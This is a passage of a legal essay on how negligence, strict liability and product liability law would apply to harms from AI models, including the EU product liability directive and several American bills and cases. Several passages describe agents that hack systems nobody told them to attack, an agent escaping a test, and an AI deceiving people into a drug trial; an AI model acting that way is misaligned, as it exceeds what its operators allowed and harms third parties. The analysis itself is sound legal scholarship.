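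Abungu proposes a modest reform for states that examine duty case by case, such as New York. Judges there would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what people intended. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery and the patient dies. At present the developer might win before trial by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure. Under Abungu's rule the case would go ahead, but the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care or that the death was too unexpected.

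Keating and Dilan Esper have criticised courts for removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that it is unfair to demand care against dangers people cannot anticipate, and pointless because people cannot prevent them. Abungu answers that foreseeability still counts at the later stages, and that a wider duty might encourage developers to build more transparent systems. The first point is convincing, but it means that the argument over how to describe the harm would continue in front of a jury. The rule would also not help a business that lost money or data to a hacking agent, since it covers only personal injury.

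Maarten Herbosch takes a milder view in *Liability of AI Agents* (2025), which Abungu discusses. He thinks negligence law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. He says a developer can be liable if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, even if the AI system's mistake was surprising. The House of Lords took a similar approach in the case of the boy in Edinburgh. But judges would still have to choose the category, and different choices could lead to opposite results. Abungu also objects that views like Herbosch's do not fully explain why courts should respond to unpredictable technology by treating more harms as foreseeable rather than fewer. The idea of abstraction choices is meant to provide that reason.

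### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting, in which debris can land somewhere unexpected even if everyone is careful.

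Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI development the same way. He argues that courts in negligence cases look too narrowly at what the defendant did. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that ran all the usual tests would therefore probably escape liability for releasing a dangerous model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

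Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, thinks courts can find that releasing a model was itself careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had answered a lawsuit by arguing that their model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers who were sued had all argued that they took reasonable precautions. These are early cases, but they suggest that developers' lawyers do not expect a jury to accept that nobody could have known.

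Foresight would still matter under strict liability. Weil acknowledges that, under the latest Restatement, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of harm even when people take reasonable care. A court would have to decide whether frontier AI is foreseeably dangerous in general, but not whether a particular developer should have foreseen a particular capability.

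A legislature could settle even the general question in advance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill that declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill also rules out the defence that an AI model acted unexpectedly. A law California passed in 2025 goes less far. It bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

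### Benefits that go to other people

Many benefits of AI go to people who do not pay the developer. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw in Firefox and Mozilla fixes it, everyone who uses the browser is safer. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would make developers pay for all the harm they cause while they earn only part of the benefit.

Suppose a feature for finding software flaws earns its developer $20 million, saves other people $100 million, and causes an expected $50 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $70 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million by offering the feature, so it would not offer it. Under negligence, it could offer the feature because doing so is reasonable, but the victims would bear the $50 million.

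Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of just over $30 million would be enough, and the victims would also receive compensation. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles individual requests. Suppose a user asks what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse too often, however large its grant. A government would have to know the value of each kind of answer to correct this.

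Weil could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, which would exclude advice about medicines. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could clearly separate these capabilities from others. A model that attacks infrastructure by itself would surely count, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code would. Judges would probably decide by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

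But Weil makes a good argument for strict liability. Negligence law requires only established precautions, so a company that has adopted them has little legal reason to invent better ones. Strict liability would reward it for doing so. That incentive matters more for AI than for cars or medicines, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe.

### Proving carelessness

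A victim of negligence has to prove what the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute calls this an "impossible burden" and cites it as a reason for strict liability, under which the victim would only have to prove that the model caused the harm.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window, because such accidents rarely happen when people are careful. He would let juries draw the same inference when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

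Ramakrishnan also sees some value in making plaintiffs investigate, because it uncovers information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate how a developer tested its model. But Ramakrishnan thinks it is probably unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly helps the public.

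His solution works best when the model's behaviour is obviously wrong. It is much less useful if a criminal breaks a task into innocent-looking requests and the model answers each one as a good programming assistant should. The victim would then still need evidence about what the developer knew and which safeguards it rejected. Strict liability does not require that evidence, which is an advantage for dual-use capabilities like hacking.

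### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one would not increase the company's loss. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a company that takes enough care can avoid liability altogether.

One of his examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The developer can choose between three safety programmes, and without any of them the chance of the catastrophe is 2 percent. The table adds what each programme would mean for society and for the company under strict liability, assuming that the company loses all its assets if the catastrophe happens.

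| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, since spending an extra $150 million on it prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, though, the company would choose the basic programme, which costs it the least overall.

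Suppose a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. Under negligence, the company could adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing if the catastrophe happened. That is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic programme, so the company would choose the advanced one. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument up to a point. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would be cheaper to adopt the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Neither rule would get a company that cared only about these costs to choose what is best for everyone.

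Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter such disasters, and proposes punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

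Current law makes such awards difficult. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and these would be 200 times the ordinary damages. The idea also depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure against. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages probably could not deter the worst risks.

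Under strict liability, the jury would not have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. But to set punitive damages, it would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, and an error of one-tenth of a percentage point would change the award by $1 billion. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

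*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer would charge more for a riskier model, so the developer would pay for some of the risk before any harm occurred. The insurer would need its own forecast of what the model could do.

Courts and legislatures can apply different liability rules to different AI harms. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation should each govern some kinds of AI or AI-related harm. One option is to keep negligence for ordinary injuries and apply strict liability to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute proposes. This would make liability less likely to suppress AI's everyday benefits. But developers are least able to pay for catastrophes, so strict liability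 would need compulsory insurance or damages for near misses to give developers enough reason to prevent catastrophes.

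## Foreseeable use and misuse in product liability

In a product liability case, the court examines the product that injured someone, and the maker may have to pay even if it was careful. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1963, ahead of other American courts. William Greenman was using a combined saw, drill and lathe when a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and hit him on the forehead. The court held that he did not have to prove the maker was careless, only that the tool was defective and had injured him while he was using it as the maker intended.

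Courts soon went beyond intended use. In 1968, General Motors argued that it had no duty to design its cars to protect people in a crash, because crashing is not an intended use of a car. A federal appeals court ruled that the company had to take reasonable care to make crashes less harmful, because they are a foreseeable result of driving. If makers answered only for intended uses, they could limit their responsibility by describing their intentions narrowly, as the explorers in Foot's cave do.

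A developer therefore gains little in a product liability case by saying it did not aim for a dangerous capability. But foreseeability still matters when the court decides whether the model is defective. American courts have also not settled whether a model is a product.

### Design defects

American law recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, defective designs and missing warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a thousand. An unintended capability fits better under the other two kinds, because every copy of the model has it and no developer has a blueprint that lists everything its model should be able to do.

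In many U.S. states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced, would write this test into federal law for AI systems.

Suppose Developer B's model learned to write exploits as a by-product of learning to program. B sells an agent built on that model, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers while preparing a market report. A patient dies, and the family has to propose a safer design. B could have filtered the training data, if that would remove the skill without making the model worse at programming. It could also have added classifiers that block exploits, or confined the agent to approved websites.

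Suppose B's model, as sold, causes an expected $60 million of harm a year. Classifiers would cut this to $20 million and cost $10 million, including the value of the legitimate requests they block. The model is probably defective without them, because they would prevent $40 million of harm. Removing the skill altogether would prevent all $60 million, but it would also make the model a worse programmer and cost customers $300 million, so B's failure to remove the skill is not a defect.

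This test uses the same arithmetic as the Hand formula, which is why many lawyers think it is negligence under another name. One practical difference is that the family can point to other products on the market. Anthropic already sells Fable 5 with such classifiers, so a developer that sells a similar model without them would struggle to argue that no safer design exists.

Requiring the plaintiff to name a safer design works badly when nobody knows of one. A developer would win if its model had a dangerous skill that no safeguard could contain. The AI LEAD Act drops the requirement where a design is "manifestly unreasonable", so a court could find that the developer should not have sold the model at all.

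Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In the hospital case it clearly was, since nobody who orders a market report expects a break-in. But if a criminal asks the same model for an exploit and gets one, the model has done what its user expected. California's Supreme Court decided in 1994 that juries should use this test only where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, and few people have such experience with AI agents. The test could also protect people less as the public learns that models can hack, because hacking would then surprise consumers less.

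### Warnings

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If B knows that its agent sometimes exploits flaws in other people's systems to finish a task, B can warn the companies that deploy the agent, and they can run it on a closed network.

Warnings are much less effective against criminal misuse. A notice that the model writes excellent exploits would practically advertise it to criminals, and the hospital will probably never see the notice. B would do better to tell the people who maintain the booking software, so that they can fix the flaw before criminals exploit it, though this is very different from putting a warning label on a medicine bottle.

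Under the AI LEAD Act, a plaintiff who sues over a missing warning would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk when the model left the developer's control, or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer would therefore owe no warning about a capability it could not have foreseen. A vague notice that the model may have surprising abilities would not protect the developer, because the bill requires enough information about foreseeable risks and safe use.

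### Misuse and later changes

Foreseeable misuse makes a product defective only if the maker could have made the misuse harder or less harmful without spoiling the product. Kitchen knives are easy to misuse, but a knife that could not stab anyone would be a poor kitchen tool. Cigarette lighters are not made for toddlers, but toddlers play with them. American regulators have required child-resistant lighters since 1994, because this misuse is predictable and a stiffer mechanism costs little.

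A model's software skill falls somewhere between a lighter, which can be made child-resistant and still work, and a knife, which has to be sharp to be useful. Blocking requests for working exploits affects few ordinary programmers, but blocking every search for flaws would hurt many. A court could therefore reasonably find a model defective for lacking the first safeguard but not for lacking the second. The attacker's crime would not by itself defeat the claim, because in most states misuse is a defense only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

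Customers can also change the product. Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and a fairly small amount of training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Makers are generally not liable for changes they could not have expected, such as a mechanic's removal of a machine's brakes. But people have removed the safeguards from many open models, so a developer that publishes weights today can hardly call this unexpected. It could still argue that it had no better design available, other than keeping the weights private.

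### Is a model a product?

American courts usually refuse to treat ideas and information as products. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim by a mother who said the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the harm came from the game's ideas. If a model's answers are like the content of a game or a book, product liability does not apply to them.

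*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known test of this question. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, explains that Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app in the same way.

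Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app. If other courts follow Conway, a developer could be liable for a defective model inside another company's product.

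The companies had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Conway answered that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech (Brittain, 2025). She ruled only that the case could continue, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered her reasoning.

Conway's distinction matters for hacking. If a model writes an exploit and a criminal runs it, the developer will say it supplied information, like the publisher of a security manual. If an agent runs the exploit itself, the software's own actions cause the harm, and the comparison with a publisher is much weaker. Product liability is therefore easier to apply to agents than to chatbots that give advice.

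Later cases have reopened the question. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product claims. AEI's *Suicides Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes the same dispute in two suits against OpenAI, one by Adam Raine's family, and adds that constitutional protection for chatbot speech would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence.

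*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in May 2026, raises a further problem because the victim had not used the product. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman choose weapons and a busy time of day. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises its position that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one".

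Bystanders can bring product claims in American courts. In 1969, California's Supreme Court suggested that they deserve more protection than buyers, who can inspect what they buy. But the tests for a defect are hard to apply to them. Chabba had no expectations of ChatGPT as a consumer, and a warning on its website would not have helped him. Joshi's most promising claim may be her design claim, which alleges that ChatGPT had no proper way to pass dangerous conversations to a human reviewer, since such a feature could protect people who have never used the app.

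Product liability fits even less well when a company has not sold anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general cited the incident in lawsuits they filed on 14 October, and that Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, an accusation they can pursue without first proving that a model is a product.

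### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by defining software as a product. Its preamble specifies that software includes AI systems, even those that customers reach over the internet, and that their developers count as manufacturers. Under the directive, as in *Garcia*, information is not a product.

The directive applies to products first marketed after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither the new rules nor the old ones, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December. A directive binds governments, so an injured person normally sues under those national laws. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they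 can, but nobody can enforce the directive itself against a private company.

Models already on the market stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which does not mention software. A "substantial modification" brings a product under the new rules. Unless other safety rules define that term, it means a change in performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that creates or increases a hazard. If an update gave a model an unforeseen ability to write exploits, the model would probably count as a new product under the directive. The developer would be worse off for not foreseeing the change in its risk assessment, because the model could otherwise have stayed under the old rules.

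Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, this means the safety "the public at large" may expect, which suits bystanders better than a test based on the buyer's expectations. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The second factor alone would miss most unintended capabilities, because a model usually acquires them in training, before anyone buys it. But under the preamble, a manufacturer whose design lets a product develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The preamble guides courts without binding them, but it leaves a developer little room to argue that it isn't liable because nobody told the agent to break in.

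Criminal misuse is harder to bring under the directive. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) shows that the original proposal required courts to consider a product's foreseeable "use and misuse". The final text mentions only use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Writing exploits to rob a hospital is predictable but not lawful. Under the directive, a maker of defective software cannot escape liability on the ground that a hacker exploited the flaw. That rule helps a patient who sues the maker of the hospital's booking software, but it does not establish that the model that found the flaw was defective.

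The directive also does not cover much of the damage that hacking does. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work. The dead patient's family would have a claim, but the hospital would not. Patients whose records the agent only copied would have to rely on privacy law.

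The directive makes defects easier to prove for those who can sue. A court must presume that a product is defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence after the claimant has shown a plausible case. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption. The claimant does not have to explain the AI system's inner workings, which removes part of the burden that victims of negligence face.

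### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Makers sometimes argue that nobody could have known about a danger when they sold the product. New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected this defense from asbestos companies in 1982. It held them liable for failing to warn even if the danger had been undiscoverable, because they had profited from the product and could spread the cost. Two years later, the same court declined to apply that rule to a drug company, and in 1991 California's Supreme Court let an asbestos maker argue that the risk had been unknowable. Most states now require a plaintiff who complains of a missing warning to show that the maker could have known of the risk, so liability for failing to warn is usually not fully strict.

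Under the EU directive, to escape liability the maker must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, regardless of what the maker knew. The EU's Court of Justice had already required in 1997 that the knowledge be accessible. A rival laboratory's secret test results would probably not count, but published work on how to bring out a model's hacking skills would, even if the developer had never read it.

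A 2001 English case under the 1985 directive narrows the defence further. The High Court ruled for patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags did. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so it does not cover a known risk that nobody can detect in a particular item. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows models like its own often learn to hack could not rely on the defence just because it was unable to tell whether a particular model had.

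The date also matters, because courts ask what anyone could have discovered when the product went on sale. By then the model exists and people can test it, so finding a capability matters more for product liability than forecasting it. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, which might excuse a developer for failing to predict its hacking skill before training, but not for releasing such a model, since ordinary hacking tests revealed the skill.

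Good tests can still miss some capabilities. Elicitation, testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, keeps improving, and someone may find a new way of prompting an old model that makes it far more dangerous. The defence could cover harm that occurs before anyone knows of the method. But under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and knowledge that emerges during that period also counts. If researchers published the method in March and a criminal used it in June, a company that ran the model on its own servers would probably have no defence.

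Member states can remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive and may keep their rules. Any new exception to the defence must cover specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A government could try to introduce one for the most capable AI models, though it would have to notify the European Commission and wait up to six months.

### Two American bills

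The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures, separate from the institute's proposal on abnormally dangerous activities. It classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It covers a harmful output "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person", and bars developers from arguing in their defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

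Foreseeability would still matter under the bill, which leaves existing state law to decide whether a model is defective. In many states the plaintiff would still have to prove a foreseeable risk and a better design. The bill lists practices for courts to look for, including tests for dangerous capabilities and plans for dealing with emergent capabilities and foreseeable misuse. Following the state of the art would not be enough if the developer had neglected these practices. A developer would also have to keep its test results for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against it.

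The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", but the definition begins with the product's "intended or known" characteristics. It clearly covers an unexpected skill that the developer found in testing. A developer could argue that it does not cover a skill that nobody found before release, and a plaintiff could answer that the skill was still the usual result of the training the developer chose.

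The bill also has a separate strict liability claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". This claim requires the use, but not the risk, to be foreseeable. The developer is liable even if it took all possible care, and the plaintiff does not have to name an alternative design. A plaintiff hurt by a capability that nobody could have foreseen would have the best chance with this claim, if the court agreed that the capability made the model defective.

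| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour | Counts as part of the design | Is no defence | Developer should remain liable, according to the preamble |
| Misuse | Covers reasonably foreseeable misuse | Courts consider safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Covers reasonable misuse, but probably not crime |
| Undiscoverable risk | Defeats a warning claim; no exception in the strict liability claim | Left mostly to state law | Is a defence if the developer proves it |
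| Changes by others | Excuse the developer if it did not anticipate them and they alone caused the harm | Excuse the developer if it proves that it could not reasonably have foreseen them and that they caused the harm | Make whoever substantially changes the product its manufacturer |
| A company's financial losses | Financial injury counts as harm, but only individuals and attorneys general can sue | Left to state law | Not covered |

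If Congress doesn't pass the AI LEAD Act before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, partly to discourage attacks by rogue agents.

Neither bill would fully resolve a case like the one at Hugging Face. The AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm, but it gives the right to sue only to individuals and attorneys general, so a company could not itself sue under it if an agent broke into its systems. The bill's tests for defective design and strict liability also apply to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and there would be no such time if an agent escaped from a test before its developer had sold or distributed it. The victim would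 probably have to sue for negligence instead, and that claim would depend on how carefully the developer ran the test.

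## Knowledge, recklessness and a developer's own warnings

A developer may have to pay for an injury whether it carelessly overlooked the danger or saw it and carried on. But American courts can add punitive damages for recklessness, liability insurers generally do not cover harm that the policyholder caused on purpose, and most serious crimes require more than carelessness. What a developer expected can therefore matter a great deal in law, even if it did not aim for the result.

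### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Under the latest Restatement of Torts, a person intends a consequence if they act either with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. Washington's Supreme Court held that he had the required intent if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want her to fall. Tort law thus treats part of what Bentham called oblique intention as intention.

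The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws, separates purpose from knowledge. People act *purposely* if a result is their conscious object, and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is practically certain. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. They are *negligent* if they should have noticed such a risk but did not. In tort law, "negligent" also covers someone who noticed a risk and misjudged it.

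English courts drew a similar line in *R v Woollin* (1998). A father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, and he denied intending either. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because the direction blurred intention with recklessness. Where a defendant did not aim to hurt anyone, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. The Court of Appeal held in 2003 that even then the jury does not have to find intention.

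Sidgwick would have counted consequences that a person foresaw as merely probable. None of these rules goes that far.

### Forecasts of 99, 30 and 1 percent

Suppose Developer B's researchers estimate, before training, how likely their model is to learn to write exploits. If they say 99 percent, B more or less knows the model will learn to. If they say 30 percent, B is aware of a serious possibility, and at 1 percent B has still foreseen the capability, though only as a remote possibility.

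But courts mostly ask what a defendant expected about the harm. Suppose a model with this skill, released without safeguards, has a 5 percent chance of leading to a deadly attack on a hospital network.

| Forecast for the capability | Resulting chance of the attack | B's likely position if it releases the model without testing or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 5% | Does not intend the attack, but probably reckless |
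| 30% | 1.5% | Possibly reckless, and probably negligent |
| 1% | 0.05% | Perhaps neither, unless the attack would be catastrophic or testing is very cheap |

Even a developer that is sure its model will have the capability is far from sure that anyone will use it in an attack, so it does not intend the attack in any of these legal senses. Whether it is reckless depends on how bad the attack could be and on its reasons for going ahead. Courts weigh much the same things in the Hand formula. Precautions also count against recklessness, because a company that spends heavily on reducing a risk is hardly disregarding it.

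With enough users, some harm becomes almost certain. If B has a million customers and one in 100,000 will try to use the model for a serious crime, B can expect about ten attempts, and the chance of no attempts is below 0.01 percent. B still does not intend those crimes under the Restatement, because its commentary limits the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular person or a small group in one area. Without this limit, the test would treat every large carmaker as killing people intentionally. Similarly, a company building a skyscraper can be sure that some workers will get hurt over the years, but it does not injure them intentionally.

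A company's expectations may also be spread across several people. A researcher may record a 30 percent forecast in a document that the manager who approves the release never reads. American courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, and in 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew. Other courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge to establish a guilty state of mind when no single employee had one. Under that approach, B might escape a finding of recklessness because its staff did not talk to one another, although letting a forecast go unread could itself be negligent.

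### Supplying tools that other people misuse

The maker of a copying device can be practically certain that some buyers will use it to break the law. In a series of copyright cases, the US Supreme Court has required more than this kind of foresight before holding a supplier liable for what its customers do.

In 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Sony was not liable for copying by owners of its Betamax video recorder. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that the majority borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods. For the seller of a copying device to be protected, the device only had to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and recording a programme to watch later was one.

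Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed file-sharing software, relied on this rule in 2005 and lost. Their software had lawful uses, but the Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a device with the object of promoting illegal use. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. They had not tried to build filters to reduce illegal use, and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough on its own to make them liable.

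In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group much like any other user.

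The Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Over two years, record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for illegal sharing and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that all nine justices voted to reverse the decision against Cox.

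Under the majority's test, a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way, and knowing that they will infringe is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

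Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a third route to liability, the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. She thought a court can sometimes infer intention from a supplier's near-certain knowledge. Cox did not have that knowledge, because a notice identified a connection but not who in the house was using it. Ochoa prefers her approach and objects that the majority overlooked a difference between products and services: Sony never dealt with its customers again after selling them a recorder, whereas Cox could stop serving a customer once it learned what they were doing.

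If courts applied the *Cox* test to hacking, Developer A and Developer B would probably both escape liability for their customers' crimes. Even A's model, which A trained to write exploits, has a substantial lawful use in security testing. But a company that advertised its model to extortionists would be liable for inducing their crimes.

It is far from clear that courts will use the test this way. *Cox* is about copyright law and *Taamneh* is about an anti-terrorism statute, and both concern liability for another person's wrong. A negligence claim concerns the supplier's own carelessness and can be based on foreseeable misuse. The Supreme Court's rules differ even within intellectual property law. Under its 1982 trademark test, a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "has reason to know" is infringing.

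AI developers are also more closely involved than Cox, which carried data that its customers chose. B's model writes the exploit, and B can usually read the request. If B's monitors repeatedly flag an account for building malware and B keeps serving it, Sotomayor's inference would be much easier to draw. And when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody asked it to attack, there may be no customer who did wrong, so a test for when suppliers answer for their customers does not fit.

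### Illinois's proposed shield

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

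To qualify, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. It can instead agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or give a federal agency access to its models for testing.

A developer could be liable for negligence if an agent it carelessly released caused $900 million of property damage while acting on its own. Oddly, the threshold would shield the developer from that liability if the damage reached $1 billion. The shield would not cover a cyberattack that a criminal directed, however large, because a person would be meaningfully involved.

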